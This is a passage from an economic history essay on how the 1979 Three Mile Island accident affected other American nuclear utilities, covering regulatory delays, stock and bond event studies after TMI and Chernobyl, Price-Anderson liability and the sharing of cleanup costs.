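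In a more recent essay in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke argues that backfits during construction raised costs more than any other regulatory tool in the period after the accident. Pielke also cites a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, in which the cost of US reactors before interest rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after the accident. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of the 1979 accident, because it also includes everything that made reactors more expensive in the decade before.

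The Shoreham plant in New York and the Diablo Canyon plant in California, two famous cases, have the same difficulty. According to Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*, Shoreham took 12 years and $4.2 billion to build, and Diablo Canyon took 17 years and $5.6 billion. Both were finished around 1985, so about half of Shoreham's construction time and nearly two-thirds of Diablo Canyon's came before the accident. Diablo Canyon's owner had been dealing since the early 1970s with the discovery of an offshore earthquake fault. The accident did more harm to Shoreham because it led the NRC to demand better evacuation plans. Benson notes that state governments opposed to nuclear power could then obstruct a licence by refusing to help with the planning. New York's officials did so, and Shoreham never went into commercial operation.

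### Orders and costs before 1979

The case against blaming the accident for the industry's decline is strong. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. Cooper (2012) calculates in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate* that by 1978 they had cancelled more generating capacity than they had completed. Benson attributes the abandonment of plants in the 1980s to high real interest rates, lower forecasts of demand and construction costs far over budget. All three could have arisen without an accident, although the NRC's response to the accident added to construction costs.

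Regulation had also tightened long before the accident. Benson's measures turn upwards around 1970. Applications for construction permits took 14 months on average if they were decided before the Calvert Cliffs ruling, and 40 months if they were pending when it came. Reviews of operating licences rose from 21 months to 46 on the same comparison. They kept lengthening through the 1970s and grew shorter again in the 1980s. If the accident had been the main cause of slow reviews, they should have lengthened after 1979. Benson also describes a 1979 study by the economist Linda Cohen. In her data on construction permits, cases in which opponents raised the danger of accidents took 11 months longer than others. She concluded that the delays came mainly from the regulator's own uncertainty about reactor safety, and little from opponents' procedural tactics.

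*Three Essays on the Political Economy of Nuclear Power* (Benson, 2021) finds that construction times have tended to rise across Western nations but have stayed comparatively short and stable in East Asia. Countries with more decentralised politics tended to build more slowly, though that result did not hold in all of the study's checks. The Three Mile Island accident is unlikely to explain the whole Western trend.

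Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the accident did enormous damage. They grant, citing a 2013 study by Hultman and Koomey, that about 40 percent of reactor cancellations came before it. But they point out that utilities had abandoned only three reactors during construction before the accident, and abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. Cancelling a reactor before construction begins is fairly cheap, but abandoning a half-built one may cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars.

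The two economists also estimate what would have happened without the accident. They use synthetic control, which combines data from other countries into an imaginary United States that matches the real one before 1979, and then see how far the two diverge. The imaginary country ends up with about 200 more reactors, which is hard to believe. American utilities had cancelled 124 reactors by the end of 2003, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, so even if every one of them had been built, the rest would have to come from new orders, which had almost stopped before the accident. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed in America but not in the comparison countries at about that time, such as a sharper fall in the growth of demand.

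Cooper's statistical analysis of 251 reactors that American utilities planned or applied to build gives a more moderate answer. It separates the effects of safety rules, demand, interest rates and industry experience. Utilities were less likely to complete a reactor when safety regulation was stricter and more likely when demand was growing quickly. With these factors accounted for, a reactor was still less likely to be completed after Three Mile Island. For construction time and cost, Cooper lists stricter regulation as a significant factor but does not list the accident separately. This is consistent with the accident having intensified an existing trend in regulation and made utilities more willing to abandon projects.

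Slow demand does not fully explain the cancellations either. Cooper points out that in the 1970s and 1980s utilities added more fossil-fuel capacity than the nuclear capacity they cancelled. They needed new power plants, but nuclear ones had become too expensive.

If 40 percent of the 124 cancellations came before the accident, it can have caused at most 60 percent, or about 74. The true number must be well below that, because weak demand and high interest rates would have led utilities to cancel many of those plants anyway. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission letter lists 12 reactors that utilities cancelled, or for which they withdrew construction permit applications, after September 1979. The timing alone does not show which of them would have survived without the accident. The list includes Davis-Besse 2 and 3 in Ohio and Greenwood 2 and 3 in Michigan. The Greenwood plants belonged to Detroit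 Edison, the company of Walter McCarthy, one of the two executives to whom scholars attribute the hostage remark. Forked River in New Jersey, also on the list, belonged to a subsidiary of General Public Utilities, the company that had the accident, so its loss did not fall on an outside utility.

The accident was almost entirely responsible for the Babcock & Wilcox closures, the eleven-month pause and the changes in the Action Plan, though the NRC might eventually have ordered some of those changes anyway. Its share of responsibility for the delays and cancellations, which accounted for most of the cost, is smaller and much less certain.

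### Which utilities paid most

Owners of unfinished reactors lost the most. The Babcock & Wilcox owners were punished most visibly, but two months without Rancho Seco probably cost between $15 million and $30 million, about as much as the lowest-cost case in the trade association's estimate for the Action Plan. A large reactor still under construction could cost its owner more than twenty times that. Utilities whose reactors were all running and came from other manufacturers lost the least. They had to buy equipment and train operators, but could do much of the work during shutdowns they had already planned.

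Utilities also had many unfinished plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted 67 plants with operating licences at the end of 1979, and 112 reactors were operable in 1990, so utilities brought more than 40 new ones into service after the accident. They abandoned others partway through construction.

A utility did not necessarily bear these costs itself. The state commission that set its prices could let it recover the spending from customers, in which case shareholders lost little, or it could refuse. Benson cites a 2021 study by Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza, which found that after protests near a nuclear plant, state commissions tended to allow its owner a lower rate of return. A utility's losses from an accident elsewhere therefore depended partly on its own state's commission.

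Some of the spending may also have made reactors safer. In Benson's data, a reactor that spent 1 percent longer under review for its operating licence had about 0.4 percent fewer reportable safety incidents each month once it was running. Benson warns that the data cannot prove that the longer review caused the reduction. If it did, part of what utilities spent lowered their own chance of an accident, and the spillover loss was smaller than the amount they spent. Interest paid on an idle plant during the licensing pause had no such benefit.

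These differences gave utilities unequal reasons to worry about the next accident. In 1980 a company with two half-built reactors could expect another Three Mile Island to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. A company with one old reactor, already paid for, might expect to lose a small fraction of that, unless the government closed every plant in the country. But only the second company had a running reactor, which could have an accident at any time. So the companies with the most reason to pay for inspections were not always the ones that most needed them.

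## What investors did to other utilities' shares and bonds

A utility with half-built reactors might not know for years what Three Mile Island would cost it, but its shareholders could sell the same afternoon. If they expected expensive new rules and a state commission reluctant to allow higher rates, the share price would fall by roughly the loss they thought the company would not recover from its customers. That fall is an estimate of E − G in the earlier arithmetic, the spillover loss minus any diversion gain.

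After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, economists studied the shares of utilities that did not own or operate the damaged plant. Most found that companies with reactors lost value within days or weeks. They disagree about whether the loss lasted, and one team found no loss.

### Separating an accident from the rest of the market

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to accidents. In the week when news of Chernobyl reached New York, the main American share indexes all fell by nearly 3 percent, so a utility whose shares also fell 3 percent had not necessarily suffered from the accident. An event study tries to remove such general movements. The researcher takes a period before the event and works out how the company's shares usually moved with the market:

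expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the return to expect when the market does not move, and β is how far the shares tend to move when the market moves by 1 percent. The abnormal return is whatever the market does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

If a utility has an α of zero and a β of 0.5, and its shares fall 3 percent while the market rises 2 percent, its expected return is 1 percent and its abnormal return is −4 percent.

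The researcher then adds up each company's abnormal returns over a window of days or weeks and averages the totals across companies. The average is statistically significant if the shares' ordinary ups and downs would rarely produce one that large.

A short measurement window may end before investors understand what has happened, while a long one includes the effects of other news. Accidents pose a particular problem because every utility experiences the event on the same date. If interest rates rose that week, all utility shares would fall together, so a sample of 80 companies would be much weaker evidence than 80 separate tests. Comparing utilities that own reactors with utilities that don't helps a good deal, because interest rates affect both.

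### The weeks after Three Mile Island

The largest estimates come from *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983), which examined 83 electric utilities. According to *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* (Aktar, 2005), the average utility in the 1983 study had lost 4 percent by the end of the fifth week. Those with at least 20 percent of their capacity in nuclear plants had lost 6.6 percent, and those operating Babcock & Wilcox reactors had lost 6.9 percent.

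The last two figures are surprisingly close. By the beginning of May, five weeks after the accident, the owners of the Babcock & Wilcox reactors had agreed to close them, yet investors had marked these companies down by only 0.3 percentage points more than other heavily nuclear utilities. The comparison is imprecise because the group was tiny and Rancho Seco's owner was a public body with no shares. Still, it fits the estimate that a two-month closure cost much less than years of delay on an unfinished plant.

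Hill and Schneeweis (1983) studied monthly returns for 64 utilities, 34 of them nuclear. According to Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012), in *The effect of the Japan 2011 disaster on nuclear and alternative energy*, the nuclear companies had significant negative abnormal returns in the month of the accident and the month after, while the non-nuclear companies' losses were not significant. Only the last three trading days of March came after the accident had begun, so the March figure mostly covers trading before it.

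Aktar ran his own analysis of 88 utilities over four trading days, from Wednesday 28 March to Monday 2 April. The average loss was 0.99 percent, a quarter of the five-week figure. Much of the bad news came later, including the Babcock & Wilcox closures and most of the NRC's bulletins.

His study is more useful for showing which companies lost most. He used a regression to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Every additional 10 percentage points of nuclear capacity went with a further loss of about half a percentage point. A reactor under construction added 1.4 points to the loss, and existing trouble with regulators added 2.6. A company with 40 percent nuclear capacity, a reactor under construction and a regulatory dispute would therefore have lost about 6 points more in four days than a company with none of these.

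Utilities whose reactors stood near large populations also seem to have lost more, by about 0.7 points for every 100,000 people within ten miles. The evidence for this is weaker, because the result passes only a lenient statistical test and Aktar had to use population figures from after 1990 for 1979.

General Public Utilities, the owner of Three Mile Island, did far worse than any of these groups. Its share price fell by half, according to *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" Upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* (Linke and Zumwalt, 1980). On 9 May 1979 the company cut its dividend and told shareholders that it faced bankruptcy unless the government helped with the costs. It lost about eight times as much, in proportion to its size, as the typical heavily nuclear utility, but there were many more of those utilities. Thirty nuclear utilities of the same size as General Public Utilities,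 each losing 6.6 percent, would together have lost about four times as much as it did. In the earlier example the peers' combined loss was about equal to the owner's, so on these figures the case for a joint organisation is stronger than the example suggested.

### Bonds

Utilities borrow heavily, and lenders also reacted to the accident. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) examined the extra interest that investors demand because a utility might not repay. This risk premium rose across the whole industry after the accident, including at companies with no reactors. It rose more at companies with reactors, but the size of the increase did not depend on how much nuclear capacity they had.

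This differs from the pattern in shares, where losses grew with nuclear capacity. One likely reason is that bondholders worry mainly about bankruptcy, since they get their interest in full unless the company fails. An accident at a single reactor had just brought General Public Utilities, a large utility, close to failure. Shareholders, by contrast, lose a little whenever a new rule raises costs, and they lose more if the company has more reactors to modify.

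A higher premium costs a company money only when it borrows again, so this too hurt the companies that were building. The Office of Technology Assessment (1984) reported in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* that electric utilities needed over $28 billion to finance new plants in 1982 and raised more than two-thirds of it from outside investors. If they had borrowed all of that outside money, every extra tenth of a percentage point of interest would have cost them about $19 million a year.

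Credit ratings in 1981 show the same division. The best ratings in the industry belonged to utilities that operated nuclear plants, and the worst to utilities still building them. A utility could evidently own a finished reactor and still be a very safe borrower.

### The study that found no loss

Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, came to a different conclusion. They compared 17 utilities that operated their own reactors with 28 that had no stake in any, using weekly returns for 121 weeks centred on the accident. When they added up the abnormal returns, the totals for both groups wandered around zero. Only General Public Utilities showed a persistent fall, which reached −121.6 percent after a year. (The figure can pass −100 percent because the method adds weekly returns together and does not compound them. Two successive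 falls of 60 percent add up to −120 percent but leave the investor with 16 percent of the money.)

They then used a second method, intervention analysis. An ordinary event study assumes that β stays the same after the event. If the accident changed how a company's shares moved with the market, the study would miscalculate the expected return and might report an abnormal return that did not exist. Intervention analysis estimates one β before the accident and another after it, and corrects for any tendency of one week's unexplained return to predict the next. It also estimates a constant weekly abnormal return for the period after the accident, which was not significant for any group or company. In the published version, *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (1986), they state that their results conflict with those of Bowen, Castanias and Daley.

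Their objection to the ordinary method is reasonable, but they found no significant abnormal return for General Public Utilities, even though its shares had halved and it had warned of bankruptcy. A test that misses a loss that large will probably miss much smaller ones at other companies.

The nuclear utilities would have had to lose more than 30 percent of their value for the loss to be statistically significant in this test. The group's weekly return had a standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, of 2.1 percent, so an average over 60 weeks has a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points. Researchers usually want an effect about twice the standard error before they call it significant. A permanent loss of 6.6 percent would average only 0.11 percent a week over the 60 weeks. The shares of General Public Utilities varied by almost 8 percent a week, so even an accumulated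 abnormal return of −86.8 percent at the end of the period was not significant.

The simpler method was also poorly suited to detecting a loss of this size. The charts of accumulated returns run from −150 to +150 percent, a scale on which a 6.6 percent fall is barely visible. The choice of companies may have mattered too. All 17 nuclear utilities had a reactor in operation, so the sample left out companies building their first one, and Aktar's regression suggests that builders did especially badly.

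| Study | Utilities | Time covered after the accident | Finding for nuclear utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aktar | 88 | 4 trading days | Larger losses with more nuclear capacity; 0.99% average for all 88 |
| Bowen and colleagues | 83 | 5 weeks | 6.6% loss for those at least 20% nuclear |
| Hill and Schneeweis | 64 | About 1 month | Significant loss |
| Linke and Zumwalt | 61, in two groups | 31 weeks | Rapid fall, then movement in line with other utilities |
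| Chen and colleagues | 45 | 60 weeks | No significant abnormal return |

The studies with short windows find a loss, but the one with the longest window does not. The shares may have recovered, or the loss may have been permanent and that study could not detect it.

### Did the accident make utility shares riskier?

Chen and colleagues found that utility shares became much more volatile. The standard deviation of weekly returns rose from 1.08 to 2.10 percent for the nuclear group and from 1.01 to 1.93 percent for the non-nuclear group, while the volatility of the market as a whole hardly changed. If the accident caused this, it nearly doubled the risk of owning electric utility shares, whether or not the company had a reactor.

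The dates make that unlikely. Linke and Zumwalt, two of the same three researchers, had earlier analyzed data ending on 27 October 1979, seven months after the accident. They found no change in volatility for the non-nuclear group and a small rise for the nuclear group, from 1.16 to 1.34 percent, which was not significant. Most of the doubling must therefore have come between November 1979 and May 1980. The Federal Reserve had changed its methods in October 1979 to fight inflation, and interest rates then swung sharply. Utilities borrow heavily and investors buy their shares largely for the dividends, so interest rates are a much better explanation than an accident the previous spring.

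Bowen and colleagues also found that utility shares became riskier after the accident. The increase was greatest for companies with more nuclear capacity or Babcock & Wilcox reactors, so some of the added risk may still have come from nuclear power.

It is unclear how much investors would care, because someone who owns shares in a hundred companies can mostly ignore a danger that affects only a few of them. Standard financial theory holds that such an investor demands a higher return only for risk that moves with the whole market. That risk, measured by β, barely changed for either group. But the executives of a nuclear utility could not spread their careers across many companies, so they may have taken the danger more seriously than their shareholders did.

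### Whether the losses lasted

If investors mark a company's shares down by 6 percent and never reverse that, the loss is permanent, but later abnormal returns average zero. A recovery would show up as positive abnormal returns, so a study that finds no abnormal returns in the months after the first shock has not shown that shareholders recovered their losses.

In an early study, Linke and Zumwalt found that the prices of nuclear utilities fell rapidly after the accident while those of non-nuclear utilities did not. After six to eight weeks the two groups were rising and falling together again, but the average gap between their prices was smaller than before, so nuclear utilities had not returned to their earlier relative price.

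The Office of Technology Assessment reported a more lasting effect. Non-nuclear shares gained over 50 cents relative to nuclear ones after the accident, and the difference lasted at least two years. On a $20 share that is about 2.5 percent. A survey of investors in the year after the accident suggests why the loss was modest. They considered nuclear risk a serious problem, but a smaller one than regulation, high interest rates or inflation. A quarter of the institutional investors said the accident had made them less keen on electric utilities. More than 82 percent of portfolio managers still recommended companies that got some of their power from reactors.

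By the late 1980s the discount was much bigger. Fuller, Hinman and Lowinger (1990), in *The Impact of Nuclear Power on the Systematic Risk and Market Value*, compared share prices with book value, the accounting value of a company's assets minus its debts. They estimated that investors valued nuclear utilities at about 20 percent less than comparable non-nuclear ones. To remove the discount, regulators would have had to let nuclear utilities earn 16.7 percent on shareholders' money in 1988, instead of the 13.7 percent they allowed. The two estimates are consistent, because an investor who wants 16.7 percent from a company that earns 13.7 percent on its book value will pay only about 82 percent of that value.

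Three Mile Island cannot account for the whole 20 percent. By then investors had also seen Chernobyl, construction costs that ran far over budget, and a public power consortium in Washington State default on bonds for unfinished reactors. In October and November 1983, after signs that three troubled plants might never open, share prices fell at 36 of the 50 companies that were building reactors, even though no accident had occurred.

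Investors were also wary of nuclear power before the 1979 accident. *Nuclear Power, Systematic Risk, and the Cost of Capital* (Farber, 1991) found that adopting nuclear power before then raised utilities' cost of equity by an average of 0.8 percent. Other researchers had found effects of about the same size for the years after the accident. If those estimates are comparable, the accident itself raised the cost of equity little further.

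Nuclear utilities that had no accident of their own probably lost a few percent of their value in the spring of 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, and kept losing ground for another decade, mostly for other reasons. The accident could plausibly have caused a lasting loss of 2 or 3 percent, but the evidence does not support blaming it for a loss of 20 percent.

### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on Saturday 26 April 1986. It was a Soviet design, unlike the reactors American utilities ran, and no American company was involved with it. If investors had judged each plant on its own engineering, American utilities' shares should hardly have moved. At the time, 99 nuclear plants were operating in the United States and 32 reactors were under construction.

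*The effect of Chernobyl on electric-utility stock prices* (Fields and Janjigian, 1989) found significant negative abnormal returns for American utilities over the 20 days after the accident, with larger losses at companies that used nuclear power. It found no change in the riskiness of the shares. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Ferstl and colleagues could not confirm any abnormal return in American shares.

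Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1993) also found that utilities lost value after Chernobyl, but the losses did not rise steadily with nuclear capacity. Companies that got less than a fifth of their power from reactors were hit hardest, and the heavily nuclear companies did better. Aktar called this an anomaly and tried to explain it by separating companies that were building reactors, or were already in trouble with regulators, from those that simply ran them. His results for 99 utilities, measured from Monday 28 April, were as follows.

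| Group | Companies | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear capacity | 37 | −0.24% (not significant) |
| Under 20% nuclear | 11 | −1.59% |
| 20% to 40% nuclear | 13 | −1.91% |
| Over 40% nuclear | 6 | −2.64% |
| Building reactors | 27 | −4.50% |
| In trouble with regulators | 17 | −5.59% |
| All utilities | 99 | −2.12% |

Some companies belong to more than one group. Subtracting the first four groups from the total leaves 32 companies, all building reactors, in trouble with regulators, or both. Their average loss works out to about 4.5 percent. They were a third of the sample but accounted for about two-thirds of the summed percentage losses.

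This probably explains the odd result of the earlier study. United Illuminating in Connecticut got only 8 percent of its power from reactors, but it was deeply involved in Seabrook, a New Hampshire reactor that could not open because of a dispute over its emergency evacuation plan. Public Service Company of New Hampshire, which was 10 percent nuclear, had put more than $1.3 billion into the same plant, and its shares lost 7.5 percent. Before Chernobyl, regulators had been considering a proposal to shrink the evacuation zone around nuclear plants from ten miles to five, which would have made planning easier. The accident presumably made investors doubt that Seabrook's owners would get the smaller zone.

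Shares in two Kansas utilities, however, rose after Chernobyl, even though the companies owned a reactor called Wolf Creek. It had gone into commercial operation the previous September, so the utilities had already got through licensing. A new plant may also have seemed safer to investors.

Aktar's results are less clear than they look. He describes the window as three days in some places and four in others. His information about the companies comes from investment surveys dated April, May and June 1986, so some of it may date from after the accident, when analysts had a new reason to write about regulatory problems. The differences between the three groups sorted by nuclear capacity are not significant in a simple comparison, though capacity does have an effect in his regression, of about 0.4 percentage points for every 10 points of nuclear share.

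His estimate of the total loss, $7.26 billion, also looks too high. If that was 2.12 percent of the companies' value, the 99 electric utilities were worth about $342 billion beforehand, or $3.5 billion each on average. That would have been about a sixth of the value of all shares on the New York Stock Exchange, then a little over $2 trillion, even though several of the utilities were very small. The 2.12 percent average gives every company equal weight, so the total loss could be higher if the biggest companies lost the most. But the companies' combined value would have had to fall by around 5 percent to bring the implied starting value down to a more believable $145 billion. The percentages are therefore more reliable than the dollar figure.

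### Who gained

After Chernobyl, shares in a group of 37 utilities without reactors fell slightly on average, although 12 rose, by as much as 3.55 percent. Aktar also tested whether utilities with spare generating capacity did better, since they might sell electricity at high prices to neighbours that had to close their reactors. He found no significant effect after either accident.

Investors thus expected nuclear utilities to gain very little business from another utility's accident, as one would predict for regional monopolies. Outside the industry, shares in heavy oil producers rose after Chernobyl because oil could replace nuclear fuel. But those producers did not operate nuclear plants, so they could not weaken an organisation of nuclear operators by staying out of it.

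### Punishing everyone or sorting

Bond investors came closest to punishing every electric utility equally, which would have given even a company that burned only coal a reason to pay for reactor inspections. Risk premiums rose throughout the industry. Share prices, however, fell little or not at all at companies without reactors. Among the other companies, the loss depended on how much nuclear capacity they had and, above all, on whether they still needed something from a regulator.

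The group with a shared fate was therefore smaller than the electricity industry, which helps self-policing. Nuclear utilities were fewer and more alike than electric utilities in general, and companies with little at stake did not need to join. INPO's per-reactor fees roughly match how investors distributed the losses, although they don't reflect the larger losses of companies still building reactors.

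Sorting by regulatory trouble could have the opposite effect, since careful operators have little to fear if investors punish only the careless ones. Aktar's 17 troubled companies lost more than twice as much as his heavily nuclear group, but this does not establish that investors singled out carelessness, because his category covers much more than that. It includes companies that were arguing with a state commission over whether customers should pay for an expensive plant, and companies whose evacuation plans had run into local opposition. A utility could run its existing reactors very well and still have either problem. The 30 nuclear utilities that had no such dispute and were not building anything still lost an average of about 1.9 percent after an accident in another country, so a good record did not protect them completely.

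Only part of that loss gives a company a reason to police others. Investors also learn about a company's own reactors from an accident elsewhere. If Three Mile Island convinced shareholders that every American reactor was more likely to melt down than they had thought, they would mark down Duke Power's shares even if they expected no new rules and no public backlash. Duke could reduce that danger by improving its own plants, but not by inspecting another company's. Event studies cannot separate this effect from the cost of new rules or public hostility. The bond results suggest that the effect mattered, because lenders seem to have worried about any utility that owned a reactor. E is therefore smaller than the fall in the share price, perhaps by a lot.

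Even so, the losses were large enough to justify paying for joint inspections. A 6.6 percent loss cost a $1 billion nuclear utility $66 million. Suppose half of that was a true spillover, and joint inspections cut the yearly chance of a serious accident somewhere in the industry by 3 percentage points. Membership would then be worth about $1 million a year to that company. INPO's 2010 budget was slightly less than $1 million per reactor, and adjusting for three decades of inflation would make it smaller still. A non-nuclear utility of the same size, which lost 0.24 percent, would gain at most $72,000 a year from the same inspections.

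Investors penalized equipment failures too lightly and too briefly to replace the inspectors. *Stock Market Reaction to Nuclear Reactor Failures* (Rothwell, 1989) studied utilities' shares after equipment failures in which a reactor shut down automatically, using cases from 1978 to 1985. Two trading days after a shutdown, the owner's daily return dropped by 0.24 percent compared with other nuclear utilities. It rose by the same amount four trading days after that, once investors learned that the reactor was undamaged. A near miss like the one at Davis-Besse would therefore have cost the owner's shareholders almost nothing.

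## Shared accident liability and the cleanup bill

Event studies can only estimate how much investors expected one company's accident to cost another, but federal law had fixed part of that cost in advance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator of a large reactor must help compensate the public after a serious accident at another operator's reactor. No utility paid anything under this rule after Three Mile Island because the damage to the public was too small. Other utilities did pledge money to clean up the wrecked reactor, though the Act did not require it.

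### The two layers

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for a nuclear accident and companies were reluctant to build reactors that might bankrupt them. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) explains that the owner of a damaged reactor relied on that insurance for the first $60 million of claims, and the government covered the next $500 million. The owner's liability ended there, and other operators owed nothing. The Act also sends all claims to the operator, even when a manufacturer or contractor is at fault.

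At the end of 1975, Congress began to shift the government's share to the industry by creating the retrospective premium. Every reactor operator owes this payment if an accident at any one plant causes more damage to the public than that plant's own insurance covers. Operators split the excess equally among their reactors, up to a limit that was originally $5 million per reactor.

The first layer was $140 million in March 1979, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Arceneaux and colleagues give $160 million for 1979, perhaps because the requirement rose during the year. With 67 licensed reactors, the second layer could raise about $335 million, and the government covered the remaining $85 million or so, up to the $560 million cap. Duke Power, which had three reactors running, would have owed at most $15 million for another company's accident. The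 government's share ended in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor.

In 1988 Congress raised the limit to $63 million per reactor and tied it to inflation. It is now about $158 million. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the second layer as a form of industry self-insurance. Each site carries $500 million of its own insurance, and 95 reactors belong to the pool. If damages exhaust both layers, operators can owe up to another 5 percent, or $7.9 million per reactor. Companies with three and ten reactors would owe the following for another company's accident.

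| Damage to the public | Owed per reactor | Three reactors | Ten reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million or less | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $2 billion | $15.8 million | $47 million | $158 million |
| $6.05 billion | $58 million | $175 million | $584 million |
| $15.5 billion | $158 million | $474 million | $1.58 billion |
| $56.8 billion | $165.9 million | $498 million | $1.66 billion |

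Arceneaux and colleagues collected plants' own estimates of the off-site cost of their worst accidents. The $6.05 billion and $56.8 billion rows show the lowest and highest of these estimates. At the highest, the two layers and the surcharge would leave about $40 billion unpaid, and Congress would have to decide what to do about it.

Operators would pay in instalments. In 2005 Congress set the full premium at $95.8 million per reactor and capped yearly payments at $15 million per reactor. Both amounts rise with inflation. The yearly cap is now roughly $25 million, and a full premium would still take between six and seven years to pay. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that operators could afford yearly assessments of $20 million to $50 million. Above that, small companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay.

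Careful and careless operators owe the same premium per reactor. An operator can make an accident at another company less likely only by getting that company to take more care. The premium is therefore a cleaner example of a spillover loss than a fall in share prices, which also reflects what investors have learned about a company's own reactors.

### What Three Mile Island cost under the Act

Insurance adjusters were ready with money by the time the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned the unspent money. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

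The insurers paid about $71 million in total, $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses. That was about half of the first layer, so Duke Power and the other outside operators owed no retrospective premium.

### Who paid for the cleanup

Price-Anderson compensates the public but does not pay to decontaminate the plant, which was by far the larger expense at Three Mile Island. *Three Mile Island*, a 1980 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO on the accident's financial consequences, estimated that decontaminating and repairing the reactor and related facilities would cost $500 million to $600 million. A year later the GAO put the cleanup at just over $1 billion. The work eventually cost about $973 million and took about 12 years.

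General Public Utilities, the plant's owner, could not afford this. It had to buy replacement electricity, and in the first year it recovered only a small part of the $233 million cost through its rates. Insurance paid for nearly all of the early cleanup. By 1981 the company's customers had paid $202 million more for electricity than they would have without the accident, but nothing towards the cleanup. The GAO expected the cleanup to be $570 million short by the end of that year.

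The company wanted everyone in the country who used nuclear electricity to share the cost, arguing that they all benefited from nuclear power. Duke Power, Commonwealth Edison and Wisconsin Electric objected to charging customers in their own states. Duke objected even though its president, Bill Lee, was INPO's first chairman, so a utility could support joint inspections and still refuse to pay for another company's accident.

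Pennsylvania's governor, Dick Thornburgh, then proposed a compromise that divided the cost among the utility industry, the federal government, General Public Utilities and others, according to GAO's early 1982 report *The Cleanup Effort at Three Mile Island*. The company by then expected to need another $656 million between 1982 and 1987. On 10 September 1981 the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, had voted to recommend that the industry contribute $192 million, or 29 percent of that amount (Governor of Pennsylvania, *Edison Electric Institute votes to recommend Electric Utility Industry invest $192 million*, 1981).

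A trade association's recommendation does not oblige any member to pay, but a Senate bill, S. 1606, offered a way to collect the money. GAO's *The Cleanup Effort at the TMI Nuclear Generating Station* noted that the bill would have charged only utilities licensed to operate nuclear plants, while earlier proposals covered most electric utilities. The narrower charge matched the pattern in share prices, which had fallen little or not at all at companies without reactors.

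The lack of money slowed the cleanup. General Public Utilities had expected to finish in 1982, but by early that year the GAO thought even 1987 was optimistic. The company's finances improved after Pennsylvania's utility commission allowed it higher rates in January 1982. By January 1985, its customers' share of the cleanup was $246 million and its own was $82 million, according to company figures quoted in TMIA's *Three Mile Island-2*. The Department of Energy's programme at the damaged reactor came to $189 million, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission memorandum.

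How much of their $192 million pledge the other utilities paid is uncertain. Customers, the company and the Department of Energy account for $517 million of the $973 million, though the true figure may be lower because some of the department's spending was on research. Subtracting the full $517 million leaves about $456 million for the insurers, the other utilities and any remaining contributors. That is enough to include the full pledge, but the utilities could have paid much less, because the insurers had already covered most of the early work. TMIA, the local campaign group, does list the nuclear industry among those who paid.

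### Why the other utilities agreed

The pledge was small for each company. Divided among 67 licensed reactors, $192 million comes to about $2.9 million each, a little over half of what utilities could have owed per reactor under Price-Anderson for a far more destructive accident. A heavily nuclear utility worth $1 billion had typically lost $66 million in stock market value. If helping with the cleanup restored even a twentieth of that loss, the contribution would pay for itself.

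Self-interest could plausibly have led other utilities to help pay for the cleanup. Lenders had raised interest rates for the whole industry after one reactor brought a large utility close to failure, and a bankruptcy would have confirmed their fears. A contaminated reactor that nobody could afford to clean up also made nuclear power look bad while other utilities were trying to get new plants licensed. The GAO also expected the industry to benefit greatly from federal research at the site. These motives are inferred from what the utilities stood to gain, and they may have mattered more to some companies than to others.

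The utilities also had some hope of passing the cost on to their customers. State commissions decided whether a contribution could go into customers' bills, and in February 1982 the executive committee of the commissioners' national association endorsed Thornburgh's plan (Governor of Pennsylvania, *Executive Committee of National Association of Regulatory Commissioners endorses Cost-Sharing Plan*, 1982). Each commission still made its own decision, but a utility's managers could now agree to help with less fear that their shareholders would bear the whole cost.

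### Did the retrospective premium create INPO?

Jack Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, thinks Price-Anderson explains why the utilities began to police one another. He writes that they "belatedly" realized after the accident that the Act had made them one another's insurers. He calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and says the industry reacted immediately by founding INPO, without any legislation or executive order.

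In 1979 the premium was too small to justify the cost of INPO by itself. Suppose the industry had a 1 percent chance each year of an accident bad enough to trigger the full $5 million premium, and INPO could eliminate that chance entirely. Membership would then save an operator an expected $50,000 a year per reactor. INPO's 2010 budget was about $950,000 per reactor, or somewhat over $300,000 in 1979 prices. For the premium alone to justify that expense, the yearly chance of such an accident would have had to exceed 6 percent, and even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island had not been bad enough to trigger the premium.

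Devanney also writes that a radiation release on the scale of Fukushima's could bring a trillion dollars in claims in the United States. That might ruin the industry in other ways, but the Act limits what each operator owes. In 1979 the most Duke could owe was $15 million, whether the claims came to $1 billion or $1 trillion.

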